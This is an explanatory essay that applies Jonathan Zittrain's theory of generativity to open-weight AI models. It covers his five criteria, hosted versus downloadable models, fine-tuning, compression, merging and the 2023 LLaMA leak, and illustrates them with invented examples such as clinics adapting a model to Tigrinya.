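# Zittrain's theory of generativity and open-weight AI models: unplanned uses, misuse and what can still be governed

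## What is generativity, and what is an open-weight model?

Generativity is a technology's capacity to change in ways its maker did not ask for, because many unconnected people can build on it without permission. Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of Internet law, developed the idea in a 2006 article and a 2008 book to explain how the personal computer (PC) and the Internet overtook more tightly controlled rivals, and why he expected their openness to provoke a backlash. An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, the public can download. Anyone with a suitable computer can then run the model, alter it and share the altered version, much as programmers could write and share new software for the PC. Applying the theory to model weights extends it beyond the PCs, networks and websites that Zittrain's article and book cover, and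 neither work establishes whether the extension holds.

### Zittrain's definition and criteria

In *The Generative Internet*, a *Harvard Law Review* article, Zittrain (2006) defined generativity as a technology's "overall capacity to produce unprompted change driven by large, varied, and uncoordinated audiences". The variety of the audience matters as well as its size. Hobbyists write programs for fun, people with an unmet need write what they cannot afford to commission, and firms write what they expect to sell. A firm that studies only existing demand can miss a good product. If its customers use adding machines, for example, it may not see how many other jobs a spreadsheet could do.

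Zittrain judged technologies by four criteria. Leverage is how much effort a technology saves, and across how many jobs. A sharp knife has more leverage than a dull one, and a Swiss Army knife has more than an ordinary sharp knife. Adaptability is the range of uses a technology has, or could have after some modification. Paper can be used for writing or for wrapping fish, whereas a ploughshare is excellent for planting but good for little else.

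Ease of mastery depends on how much skill people need to use and adapt a technology. Paper aeroplanes are easy enough for a small child to fold, while real aeroplanes are hard to fly and harder to modify, and a botched modification can injure someone. The remaining criterion, accessibility, is how easily people can get a technology and the information needed to master it. High prices, regulation and secrecy all reduce accessibility. Zittrain considered cars moderately accessible because driving is easy to learn, but cars are expensive and the government can take away a driver's licence.

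In *The Generative Pattern*, the fourth chapter of *The Future of the Internet—And How to Stop It*, Zittrain (2008) added a fifth criterion, transferability, which is how easily one person's change can reach other people, including those with no expertise. His example of a technology that lacks it is the 75-in-1 Electronic Project Kit, a cardboard toy covered in components that a child could wire up as a radio or a doorbell. A child who invented a new gadget with the kit could not send it to a friend, who had to rewire a second kit by hand. A PC program can reach tens of millions of machines in moments, and people can run it without knowing how it works.

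The five criteria tend to reinforce one another, and a serious shortfall in one usually makes a system much less generative. Lego bricks are easy to master and can form almost any shape, but even a skilled builder can make only small plastic objects with them. As an exception, Zittrain allowed that a system that is hard to master can still be generative if a small but varied group of skilled people shares its work with everyone else.

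In 2008 he also redefined generativity as the capacity for "unanticipated change through unfiltered contributions from broad and varied audiences". "Unfiltered" makes explicit that no gatekeeper approves a contribution before other people can use it. The new definition also puts more emphasis on surprise. In 2006 he had used the Swiss Army knife as a model of leverage, but he now used it to illustrate a limit, because it has plenty of tools but many of them do one specialised job.

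Zittrain accepted that specialised appliances are often safer and easier to use than generative tools. He also distinguished generativity from having public source code. Outsiders could not normally read or change the code of Microsoft Windows, but he counted it as generative because they could write programs that changed nearly anything a Windows PC did. The TiVo, a digital video recorder, was not generative even though it ran on Linux, an operating system whose code anyone may read and reuse, because the box would run almost nothing except the programs that TiVo had chosen for it.

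### The generative grid

Zittrain's main example is the combination of the PC, which ran code from any source, and the Internet, which moved data for any purpose between any two machines. He called this combination the generative grid. On it, an amateur's program could go from first release to mass popularity in months or even days. He introduced the concept partly to correct fellow scholars, who defended the neutrality of the network but took the openness of the PC for granted. In his view, a neutral network would help little if the machines connected to it ran only approved programs.

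Windows PCs at first had no ready way to connect to the Internet, and no major software company hurried to supply one. Peter Tattam, an employee of the psychology department at the University of Tasmania, wrote a program called Trumpet Winsock that let them connect, and distributed it himself. Microsoft later built the same function into Windows 95. CompuServe, a proprietary online service, had almost two million subscribers by 1994, but only the company and its formal partners could add features, and its core functions had barely changed in a decade.

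### From openness to lockdown

Zittrain thought that this kind of success tends to undermine itself. He set out the sequence most clearly in *Solutions*, the opening of Part III of the 2008 book. A technology begins in a backwater, where enthusiasts share it unfinished. Outsiders improve it, the improvements attract more users, and some of those users improve it further, until firms package it for a mass market. That market includes people with no interest in how the technology works, and it attracts others who profit from abusing it. Users harmed by the abuse look for something safer. The obvious remedy is lockdown, which replaces the openly extensible versions with ones that a gatekeeper controls.

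Abuse was hard to prevent because it relied on the same openness to strangers' programs that allowed innovation. Chapter 3 of the 2008 book illustrates this with a story about telephones. In the 1970s some callers discovered that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced a 2,600-hertz tone, which AT&T's long-distance network used to recognise an idle line. By blowing the whistle at the right moment, they could make calls without paying. AT&T controlled the whole network, so it was able to stop this by separating the signals that ran the system from the sounds callers made. The Internet can't be fixed the same way. It delivers programs as well as data, and a PC that accepts useful programs from strangers can also accept harmful ones. Blocking strangers' programs would end most of the abuse but also most of the generativity.

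An early sign of the danger came on November 2, 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a self-copying program that infected an estimated five to ten per cent of all machines on the Internet within a day. Engineers issued repairs and called for better ethics among programmers, and little worse happened for years. Zittrain attributed this to a hacker culture that discouraged destruction, professional administrators who watched over institutional machines, home users who connected only briefly by telephone, and the lack of any profit in writing viruses.

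By the early 2000s these protections had weakened. Zittrain cites an experiment from autumn 2003 in which a researcher put a PC online that appeared to forward anyone's e-mail but actually discarded it. Spammers found the PC within ten hours. Over the next 66 hours, it logged attempts to send 229,468 different messages to about 3.4 million recipients.

Abuse of open PCs could lead to lockdown if frightened customers bought closed devices instead. Western regulators had mostly left the open PC alone, and copyright owners had failed to get it closed. In an essay drawn from the introduction to *The Future of the Internet*, Zittrain (2008) compared two products that Steve Jobs had launched thirty years apart. Anyone could write programs for the Apple II. The iPhone of 2007 ran only what Apple put on it, and Jobs presented this as a benefit: "You don't want your phone to be like a PC." When Zittrain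 wrote, Apple was about to allow outside software, but only from registered developers and through its own store. He called such systems "contingently generative" because outsiders can contribute only as long as the platform's owner lets them.

The iPhone is also what Zittrain called a tethered appliance, a device or service that its maker can change or disable after sale. Anyone who can compel the maker can therefore have this done to devices customers already own. Chapter 5 of the 2008 book describes a court order of August 2006 against EchoStar, a satellite television company that had lost a patent case to TiVo. The court in Marshall, Texas, gave EchoStar thirty days to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes that customers already had. Millions of boxes were in use, and EchoStar could have obeyed with a single software update. The order was on hold during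 an appeal when the book came out, and no recorders had been disabled. Still, nobody would have sought such an order against conventional video recorders, because enforcing it would have meant house-to-house searches.

Zittrain's theory can be read as predicting pressure towards lockdown without treating lockdown as inevitable. By 2008, the growth and abuse in his sequence had already happened, but a general lockdown had not, and he was writing in the hope of preventing one. He drew the pattern mainly from the PC and the Internet, which are too closely linked to count as independent evidence. In his third case, Wikipedia, vandals exploited the open editing, but volunteers had so far contained much of the damage without closing the site. *After the Stall*, the opening of Part II of the book, describes a pattern of boom, bust and "possible renewal", and allows that open and closed systems can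 exist side by side.

### What weights are

A language model is a very large calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model multiplies and combines these lists with its weights, layer after layer, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

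Training sets the weights. The developer's software compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually followed in the training text, and measures the error. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

After many such shifts, the weights hold what the model has learned. The developer can save them as a file and copy it like any other.

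With a hosted model, that file stays on the provider's servers, and users send requests to it through an app or a programming interface. The provider can log a request, refuse it, replace the model overnight or withdraw it. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) recounts how an export-control order from the US Commerce Department that year forced the AI company Anthropic to take two hosted models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. Like the order against EchoStar, it worked because it bound a company that controlled the product. Zittrain had already grouped Web services with tethered appliances for this reason.

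Once an open-weight model is on someone else's computer, its developer has no such control over that copy. The leading families in 2026 include those of three Chinese companies, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek. In August Stanford HAI described Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as the most powerful open-weight models yet. Not everyone who is allowed to download a model can run it. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion weights, which at two bytes each would fill 4.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any home computer.

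### Open weights and open source

People often call open-weight models "open source", but the two terms differ. For ordinary software, open source has a fairly settled meaning: the code is public, and a licence lets anyone use, change and share it. An AI model involves code, training data and weights, and a developer can release any one of these and keep the others secret. An open-weight release includes the weights and may include nothing else.

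When developers release only a model's weights, says James Landay, a director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." Stanford HAI reserves the term "open model" for those that reach "Open Science", the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. Developers at that tier release the code, the tools and the training data, or at least a thorough account of the data that outsiders can audit. Landay argues that the weights alone show how a finished system behaves but reveal little about how it was made. A researcher who wants to know how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions, for example, needs to see the data.

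Landay is concerned with whether people can understand and reproduce a model, while Zittrain asked whether strangers can build on a technology and share the results. The example of Windows suggests that a model could fail Landay's test and still be generative. Missing data could still make it less generative, because Zittrain's definition of accessibility includes the information people need to master a technology.

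### One model and its descendants

Suppose a company releases Heron, an invented base model with 8 billion weights. Each weight takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, so the file is 16 gigabytes. A veterinary college downloads Heron and runs it on its own computer, so no outside company sees what the staff type into it.

Heron answers questions about cattle diseases poorly, so the college fine-tunes it, which means training it further on new data. The college uses several thousand of its own case notes, and the rule for adjusting the weights is the same as in the original training. The result, Heron-Vet, is a derivative of Heron, and the college is a downstream modifier, meaning someone who alters a model that someone else released.

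The college can leave all 8 billion weights fixed and train only an adapter, a small add-on that stores corrections to them. Suppose one of Heron's tables of weights has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter expresses the correction to this table as the product of two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 16 and the other of 16 by 4,096. These contain 131,072 numbers in total, less than one per cent of the original. Training so few numbers takes much less memory, which makes the job feasible for small organisations and individuals. The college can publish the adapter alone, or add the corrections into Heron's weights and publish the whole model. Some providers of hosted models also sell fine-tuning, but the altered weights normally stay on the provider's servers, and the provider can refuse the data or end the service.

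A hobbyist who has never had contact with the college now makes a compressed copy of Heron-Vet. The compression program divides the weights into small groups, records a scale for each group, and rounds each weight to one of sixteen steps on that scale. Each step can be stored in four bits, so the file shrinks from 16 gigabytes to a little over 4 and fits on an ordinary laptop, though the rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate.

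Someone else wants a veterinary model that is fluent in Swahili, and a translator has already fine-tuned Heron for that language. Merging combines the two derivatives without any new training. The simplest method is to average their weights, so 0.30 in one model and 0.34 in the other become 0.32. This can work because both models started from Heron and their corresponding weights still have similar functions. Averaging two unrelated models would normally produce nonsense. Neither the college nor the translator had to approve the merge beyond publishing under a licence that permits it. Even where a licence forbids redistribution, nothing in the file itself prevents copying.

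Finally, a software developer builds an app for farmers around the compressed copy of Heron-Vet. The app adds a screen, some standing instructions and a filter that blocks questions about dangerous drug doses. It doesn't change the weights, so it is an application of the model, not another derivative. Its lineage, the record of which model came from which, runs back through the compressed copy and Heron-Vet to Heron, provided each person wrote down which model they started from.

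Heron's developer may have added safeguards, such as training the model to decline harmful requests and running filters on its own servers for customers who use a hosted version. The trained refusals are part of the weights, so downloaded copies include them, though later fine-tuning can weaken them. Downloaded copies don't include the filters. If the developer finds a fault in Heron a year later and posts corrected weights, the farmers' app will keep running the old ones until the app's developer learns of the correction and someone fine-tunes and compresses the new file.

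## Do open-weight models meet Zittrain's criteria?

Open-weight models do well on Zittrain's five criteria, but so do hosted models that outside programmers can reach through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands for using one program from another. Open-weight models are most clearly ahead in how far people can change the model and share the changed version. Hosted models are usually easier to start with. Zittrain graded neither kind and put no numbers on his criteria, so the grades for the two models extend his definitions to technology he was not writing about. The grades for the PC follow his descriptions and assume an Internet connection.

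| Criterion | PC in 2006 | Hosted model with an API | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | High. The operating system handles routine work for programmers. | Very high. One request can replace a whole program. | Very high, though usually a little behind the best hosted models. |
| Adaptability | High. It runs programs from any source. | Medium to high. Outsiders can build on the model but can change its weights only as the provider allows. | High. Outsiders can build on the model and also retrain it. |
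| Ease of mastery | Medium. Most people can use one, and many teach themselves to program. | High. Plain language is enough to begin. | Medium. Ready-made apps are easy to use, but retraining takes skill. |
| Accessibility | High. Prices vary widely, and nobody has to approve a program. | Medium. Starting is cheap, but the provider can refuse or drop a user. | Medium to high. The file is usually free, but large models need costly hardware and developers often keep the training data secret. |
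| Transferability | High. Programs spread to millions of machines. | Medium. Instructions and apps spread easily, but altered weights stay with the provider. | High. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy of the altered model. |

### The criteria one by one

Zittrain traced much of the PC's leverage to its operating system, which spares programmers routine work. For example, a program can print through the operating system without handling the details of the printer. Language models save far more effort, because a single request can do a job that once required someone to write software. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones on this criterion. *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), a law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, cites an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that they trail the best closed models by about three months on average.

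The PC was adaptable because its software was separate from its hardware. A "smart" typewriter left the factory with its functions built in, while a PC could take on a new job whenever its owner loaded a new program. Similarly, a user's instructions can turn a language model from a translator into a proofreader without changing its weights. This is true of both hosted and open-weight models, so a hosted model already has much of the adaptability that Zittrain admired in the PC.

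Hosted models probably meet Zittrain's ease-of-mastery criterion better than the PC did. Early PC makers supplied programming languages with their machines so that owners could learn to write software, and Zittrain compared the simpler languages to automatic transmissions in cars. Instructions in ordinary English are simpler still. They also work on open-weight models, but someone has to install the model first, and retraining it takes technical skill.

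Accessibility is harder to grade because the two kinds of model have different barriers. A provider can easily revoke access to a hosted model, much as a government can revoke a driving licence. Users of open-weight models don't depend on such access, though some licences impose conditions. Nobel and colleagues note that Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence, and that an accompanying policy prohibits certain uses. DeepSeek allows commercial use and any modification of its R1 model.

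### An example: adapting a model to Tigrinya

Suppose a group of clinics in northern Ethiopia wants a model that can explain prescriptions in Tigrinya, a language with millions of speakers but relatively little text online. They can use a hosted model or download Heron, the invented open-weight model with 8 billion weights.

Both models may handle the Tigrinya script poorly. Developers usually derive the rules for splitting text into tokens from writing that is mostly in English and a few other widely used languages. A common English word is often a single token. A Tigrinya character takes three bytes, and software with no token for that character may use one token per byte. The greeting *selam*, three characters in Tigrinya script, could then take nine tokens. Hosted providers generally charge by the token, so each sentence would cost more than its English equivalent.

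With the hosted model, a nurse who speaks Tigrinya could begin the same day. The clinics open an account, accept the provider's terms, and write instructions that include a glossary and some sample translations. If the instructions are 20,000 tokens long and the clinics send them with each of 1,000 requests a day, they add 20 million tokens a day. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that costs $20 a day, or $7,300 a year. The clinics need no special hardware and hardly any programming. But the provider has to accept them as customers, and patients' details leave the clinics' computers. If the provider sells fine-tuning, it also decides which models customers can fine-tune and what data they can use. The clinics can't change how the provider's software splits words into tokens.

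The clinics need no one's approval for what they do with Heron, as long as the licence permits it. Their cheapest option is to train an adapter on a compressed copy, which leaves enough memory for the training on a good home graphics card. If the adapter corrects 200 of Heron's tables, with 131,072 numbers for each, it contains about 26 million numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about 52 megabytes, roughly one three-hundredth of Heron's size. An adapter this small can easily change the tone or format of Heron's answers, but it is usually a weak way to train Heron in a language it handles very poorly.

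Retraining all 8 billion weights would go further. A standard method needs about 16 bytes of memory for each weight, because it stores the slope of the error and some running averages as well as the weight itself. That comes to 128 gigabytes, far more than a home graphics card holds, so the clinics would probably have to rent hardware. They could also add 5,000 Tigrinya tokens, so that *Selam* could take one token instead of nine. Each new token needs its own list of 4,096 numbers, which adds about 20 million weights that training has to set from scratch.

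This route requires more skill. Someone has to collect and clean the text, choose the training settings, and check that Heron hasn't become worse at other things, such as the names of medicines. A coding assistant can write the training program, but only a fluent speaker can judge the answers. The shortage of Tigrinya text remains a problem whichever model the clinics choose.

Clinics that need usable answers this month may well be better off with the hosted model, particularly if it is much larger than Heron and can already handle some Tigrinya. Heron's advantage is that, if the retraining works, a Tigrinya newspaper can later download the retrained model and adapt it again without contacting the clinics. The clinics could share their glossary and instructions for the hosted model just as freely, but the newspaper would need its own account, and the instructions might work less well once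 the provider replaced the model.

### If Windows was generative, why not a hosted model?

It is hard to reserve the word "generative" for open-weight models, because Zittrain applied it to Windows, whose code is secret. In 2006 he argued that the PC's generativity "depends little" on whether outsiders can alter the operating system. Windows gave outsiders' programs access to a machine's printers, cameras and storage, and programmers who wanted Windows to behave differently could usually imitate the change with a program running on top of it. Zittrain (2008), in *The Generative Pattern*, added that users could even run Linux on top of Windows.

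A hosted model with an API resembles Windows in this respect. The weights are secret, but a programmer can build a tutoring app or a legal search tool on the model, usually without asking the provider to approve the idea.

Zittrain discussed a close equivalent of hosted models, the Google Maps API. He considered it generative because outsiders had used it to plot running routes and the locations of traffic cameras, but in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008) he also called it "contingent". Google gave each developer a key and reserved the right to revoke it at any time for any reason, or to end the whole service. He thought software built on such an API was "much more precarious" than Windows software, because people who had Windows could keep using it for years even if Microsoft objected. His case for Windows therefore depended both on outsiders being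 able to build almost anything on it and on Microsoft not being able to take it back easily. Hosted models match Windows fairly well on the first point but poorly on the second.

Open weights also let people change the model itself. By Zittrain's reasoning about Windows, this matters only when outsiders can't get the same effect by building on top of it. That is probably more common with language models than with operating systems, because so much of what a model does depends on its weights. The clinics can put a glossary in the prompt, but they can't add new tokens to a hosted model. This advantage may shrink as models improve, because a model that can pick up a language from a grammar and a dictionary in the prompt needs less retraining.

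Private use is another advantage. Zittrain listed surveillance as one way that whoever controls a tethered appliance can control what people do with it. A clinic that runs Heron on its own computer doesn't have to show anyone its patients' details or explain an experiment that a provider might find odd. Nobel and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Llama 3.1 performed about as well as leading proprietary models at suggesting diagnoses for complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital. If that result carries over to ordinary practice, hospitals could keep their records in house without accepting much worse answers.

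A developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Zittrain contrasted tethered products with music records, which a musician cannot recall after selling them. He described how Google closed its video store in 2007 and disabled videos that customers had bought. He also warned that people may stay with a platform only because they cannot get their data out. Customers could be tied to an AI provider in the same way if their fine-tuned weights stay on its servers.

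In *Dr. Generative*, their review of Zittrain's book, the law professors Grimmelmann and Ohm (2010) doubted that remote control has much to do with generativity. A PC that updates itself over the Internet is tethered to its maker, but its owner can still program it. Nobody can build anything on a satellite navigation unit, even though it may have no such connection. They would rather defend people against remote deletion on grounds of freedom and dignity.

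Their examples show that tethering and generativity can vary separately. Still, people may be less willing to build on a model's API if they think the provider might withdraw the model. The iPhone's history suggests that many developers will accept that risk. Apple had to approve every app and could disable it remotely, yet developers had produced more than 100,000 by November 2009. Grimmelmann and Ohm thought that requiring approval in advance harmed generativity more than the power to remove apps later. On that view, a hosted model open to any paying developer is more generative than Apple's store was.

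### Generative enough

Grimmelmann and Ohm admired the theory but complained that Zittrain never explained how to measure generativity. His five criteria hardly appear outside the chapter that introduces them, and in the rest of the book he mostly sorts examples into generative and sterile. By their count, even the original iPhone, his main example of a sterile device, met three of the five, because it made many tasks easier, people learned to use it quickly, and Apple soon cut the price. Adding up the grades for hosted and open-weight models would therefore prove little. Hosted models do better on ease of mastery and open-weight models on transferability, and Zittrain gives no rule for weighing one against the other.

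Grimmelmann and Ohm proposed that generativity is "essential but can never be absolute". Designers restrict it in one place to increase it in another. Before the Apple II, hobbyists often had to solder a computer together to be able to program it. The Apple II came assembled, which left less freedom to alter the hardware but allowed many more people to write software. Similarly, assembly language, which is close to the machine's instructions, gives a programmer very fine control, but most people get more done in a language that is easier to learn.

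By this reasoning, a hosted model that understands plain language may be more generative than an open-weight model for most people. A few people can do remarkable things by retraining a model, but most would rather not have to, just as most would rather not solder.

Open weights may still be necessary. Grimmelmann and Ohm wanted to judge whole systems by whether enough people have access to sufficiently generative technology. Under that test, locked-down parts are acceptable if there are good alternatives. In 2010, they were not very worried about Apple's control of the iPhone, because dissatisfied developers could move to Android and other rivals. Open-weight models could put similar pressure on hosted providers, which would benefit even people who never download one.

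Zittrain and David Post, another Internet law scholar, had already disagreed about whether the alternatives would last. Post told Zittrain that 400 million open PCs would be just as generative if people also owned 500 million locked-down TiVos. Zittrain answered that people might stop buying open PCs once they could do everything they wanted in a browser. Open-weight models face a comparable risk, because fewer people would bother to improve them if hosted models became good and cheap enough for nearly everybody.

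### A property of the technology, or an outcome?

The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies Internet policy, raised a more basic objection in its 2008 review of the book, which was that Zittrain used "generativity" in two ways. Sometimes he meant a property of tools, as when he compared hammers and duct tape with more specialised products. At other times he meant how much control users had within a system of tools and people. The reviewer concluded that generativity was "an outcome rather than a design property", and that politics, economics and history influenced it more than designers did.

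One of the reviewer's examples was North Korea, where the law requires manufacturers to build radios that receive only official stations. Zittrain saw these radios as an example of what a locked device can do. The reviewer thought that the underlying problem was dictatorship and that better radios would not solve it.

For open weights, the objection means that a file can't be generative by itself. People might build dozens of new tools with a copy of Heron in a city with cheap hardware and skilled programmers, and none with the same copy in a place without them. Companies also have their own reasons for releasing weights. Nobel and colleagues describe Meta's release of Llama as a calculated attempt to get developers building on its technology and to undercut rivals that charged for access.

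Zittrain had partly anticipated this. He called generativity a capacity, and in *The Generative Pattern* he wrote that it also depends on social behaviour, including whether users see themselves as contributors or merely as consumers. Design still matters in the North Korean example, since the government relies on the radios' design to enforce its policy. Even with favourable politics, the clinics in Ethiopia couldn't retrain a model whose weights they didn't have. It seems fairest to use the five criteria to describe what a technology permits, and to find out separately what people have done with it.

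### The layers around the weights

Nobel and colleagues argue that calling an AI system simply open or closed is a mistake. They divide it into eight components: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions), operational controls and records, applications, and the people who do the work. Each can be more or less open, and different organisations often control different components.

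This complicates the comparison with the PC. Zittrain pictured the PC as an hourglass, with the operating system at the narrow middle, a wide variety of applications above it, and cheap, interchangeable hardware below. Open weights could take the place of the operating system, with a similar variety of applications above them, but the hardware layer would be narrow too. Nobel and colleagues describe a market for AI hardware in which Nvidia and Google dominate chip design, Taiwan's TSMC dominates manufacturing, and the Dutch company ASML supplies essential equipment. Developers who use Nvidia's chips also depend on its proprietary software, CUDA, which makes switching suppliers difficult. Training data has no real place in the hourglass, because a PC's functions were not learned from examples.

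Nobel and colleagues conclude that a closed component can limit the value of an open one. If only a few proprietary computing clusters can run an open-weight model, whoever controls those clusters effectively decides who can use the model. Grimmelmann and Ohm, though, gave examples of open systems thriving on closed foundations. The Apple II's owners, for instance, couldn't easily modify its microprocessor, but they could buy the machine and run what they liked on it. It probably matters more that people can get a closed foundation on reasonable terms and keep it than that they can redesign it.

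Two products with identical weights can behave very differently if their system prompts or filters differ. An application with public code can still depend on a hosted model, and its users then have no more control over the model than any other customer. A full comparison with the PC would therefore have to grade a whole product, such as the clinics' finished prescription service, as well as the weights inside it.

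### Where the comparison with the PC breaks down

People cannot read weights as they read source code. If a program prints the wrong date, a programmer can find the faulty instruction, correct it, and show colleagues exactly what changed. Heron's file contains 8 billion unlabelled numbers. Its handling of Tigrinya verbs depends on a great many of them, most of which affect other things too. Researchers can identify only some of the patterns inside models. The clinics therefore change Heron by training it on examples, then test it for side effects. The newspaper that downloads their version has to test it again or trust the clinics.

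Outsiders couldn't read Windows's source code either, but programmers could look up what its commands did. The clinics have no comparable manual for predicting how another round of fine-tuning will change Heron.

Cost is another difference. Someone who wrote a program on a home PC in 2006 could normally run it on the same machine, and so could everyone who received a copy. Zittrain cited an estimate of about eighteen million amateur programmers worldwide, three times the number of professionals. Such people can afford to run small open-weight models, but not the largest. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion weights and would take up 1.2 terabytes even compressed to four bits per weight. Nine processors with 140 gigabytes of memory each would be needed just to hold the file.

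Most people who want to run a model of that size have to rent hardware, and the hardware's owner can set prices and conditions or refuse to serve them. They are still better off than customers of a hosted model, because they can take the model file to a competitor. But the people who can afford to alter the largest models are probably fewer and less varied than the hobbyists who wrote software for the PC.

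Without the training data, outsiders also can't rebuild the base model. Anyone with the source code of Linux can produce a working copy, and volunteers could continue developing it if the current maintainers stopped. Heron's users can keep altering the released weights, but they can't remove a bad source from the original data and retrain the model. Even companies known for openness often disclose little about their data. Nobel and colleagues give the example of the French company Mistral, which released the weights of Mistral 7B but refused to describe its data, citing competition. Publishing the data would solve only part of the problem, because developers often filter it with other models that may be secret, and training a large model from scratch is expensive.

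The lack of data does little to stop people from building on a model they already have, but it makes it harder for outsiders to produce the next generation of models themselves. For those, they depend on companies that may change their minds about releasing weights. Meta had promoted Llama as proof that openness and profit could go together, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

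## What have outsiders built, and how much of it was unforeseen?

Since 2023, outsiders have run language models on laptops and phones, combined them without retraining, and removed restrictions that developers had built in. Zittrain's 2008 definition of a generative technology depends on unanticipated change, but it gives no way to tell whether anyone anticipated a particular use. Because most uses look obvious in hindsight, it is safer to check what the developers wrote when they released the models.

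### A test of "unforeseen"

Companies usually release a model with an announcement, a licence and a model card, which describes the model and its intended uses. A use counts as named in advance if these documents list it as intended or prohibited, since a company can't prohibit something it hasn't thought of. A use counts as foreseeable in kind if it is a variation on something in the documents or in earlier published research. Any other use counts as unanticipated.

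The test for whether a use was foreseen has to ignore vague phrases. When Meta released its language model LLaMA in 2023, it said it looked forward to seeing what the community would "eventually build". If that counted as naming a use, every later use of LLaMA would count as foreseen. A company's silence about a use is also weak evidence that the use was unforeseen, because the company may have foreseen it and preferred not to mention it.

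A maker can also foresee a use without asking for it. Zittrain's 2006 definition requires only that the maker didn't ask for the change, which makes it easier to meet than his 2008 definition.

### Language models on laptops

LLaMA was a family of four models with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. According to Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on February 24, researchers had to apply for access case by case, and the licence prohibited commercial use. Meta AI's *LLaMA Model Card* lists research on language models as the primary use and AI researchers as the primary users, and warns against building applications on LLaMA without first assessing the risks.

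These limits lasted about a week. On March 3 someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. CyberScoop reported that copies quickly spread across the Internet and that someone had proposed adding a download link to Meta's code page. Stanley (2025) recounts in *Open vs. Closed* that Meta sent takedown requests, but the weights remained widely available. The company said it would carry on with open research, Fortune (2023) reported.

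On March 10 Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook. It rounded each weight to four bits, which shrank the smallest model to about 4 gigabytes. In notes that the software developer Simon Willison later quoted, Gerganov wrote that the program "was hacked in an evening" and might not work correctly.

*Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) describes running the smallest model on a laptop that night and the 13-billion-weight model the next morning. By March 12 someone had the smallest one running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, at about ten seconds per token. A day later someone else had it running on a phone at 26 seconds per token. At those speeds, a 100-token answer would take about 17 minutes on the Pi and 43 on the phone, so these were demonstrations more than useful products.

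The general idea of running the models on laptops was foreseeable. In *LLaMA*, the paper that introduced the models, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported that the 13-billion-weight version ran on a single graphics processor (GPU) and beat the much larger GPT-3 on most tests. They expected this to widen access to language models. They used a data-centre GPU, but the step from one such chip to a good laptop is one of degree.

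The timing was more surprising. Willison, who followed the field closely, had expected to wait "a few more years" before running a model of that class at home. Meta also had different users in mind. Its documents describe approved researchers, but within two weeks hobbyists were competing to run LLaMA on the smallest device they could find.

The leak broke Meta's terms, but llama.cpp did not depend on it, because an approved researcher could have used the program on weights Meta had supplied. People now commonly run models at home, using weights that companies release to everyone. Willison's 2023 notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, now appear beside a post from November 2026 about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with about 27 billion weights, on a laptop.

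### Merging models without retraining

Merging first became popular among image makers. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, enthusiasts fine-tuned it for anime, photorealism and other styles, then merged the fine-tuned models. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, recall that for some time these merged models were the most popular versions, ahead of the originals and the fine-tunes.

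A free program called MergeKit made the same thing easy with language models. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes how a user writes a short recipe that lists the models and a method for combining them. The program loads only the weights it needs at each step, so it can run on a laptop with no GPU. By 2024 people had used it to make thousands of models.

Averaging the weights of two models tends to dilute what each has learned. A method called task arithmetic starts from the base model and adds the changes instead:

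merged weight = base weight + (first fine-tuned weight − base weight) + (second fine-tuned weight − base weight)

Suppose one of Heron's weights is 0.25, and it rose to 0.30 in the veterinary version and 0.34 in the Swahili version. Averaging the two versions gives 0.32. Task arithmetic adds the changes of 0.05 and 0.09 to the base, which gives 0.39. If the Swahili training had lowered the weight instead, the two changes would partly cancel out. A more elaborate method, TIES-Merging, handles such conflicts by discarding small changes and those that go against the prevailing direction.

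In a stranger method called "frankenmerging", users stack whole layers from different models into a new model of unusual size, such as the popular Goliath-120b. Nobody trained those layers to work together, and enthusiasts found usable combinations mostly by trial and error.

Akiba and colleagues reported in March 2024 that merged models dominated the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, although many people regarded merging as "a form of black art or alchemy". They automated the search for ways to merge models with an algorithm that tries many combinations and builds on the best ones. The algorithm combined Japanese-language and mathematical models into a Japanese model that could do mathematics. This model has 7 billion weights and beat some earlier Japanese models with 70 billion.

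Other gains have been smaller. Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2. Their best merge scored 36.9 per cent on one set of medical exam questions, well above Meditron's 24.1 but only slightly above the chat model's 35.5.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested merging more broadly in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They collected twelve public fine-tunes of each of four base models and merged randomly chosen groups with six methods. Across sixteen tests, only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably beat both the base model and the best single fine-tune, generally by less than one per cent. Leaderboards probably make merging look better because they show the best of many attempts, while Hitit and colleagues averaged over random choices.

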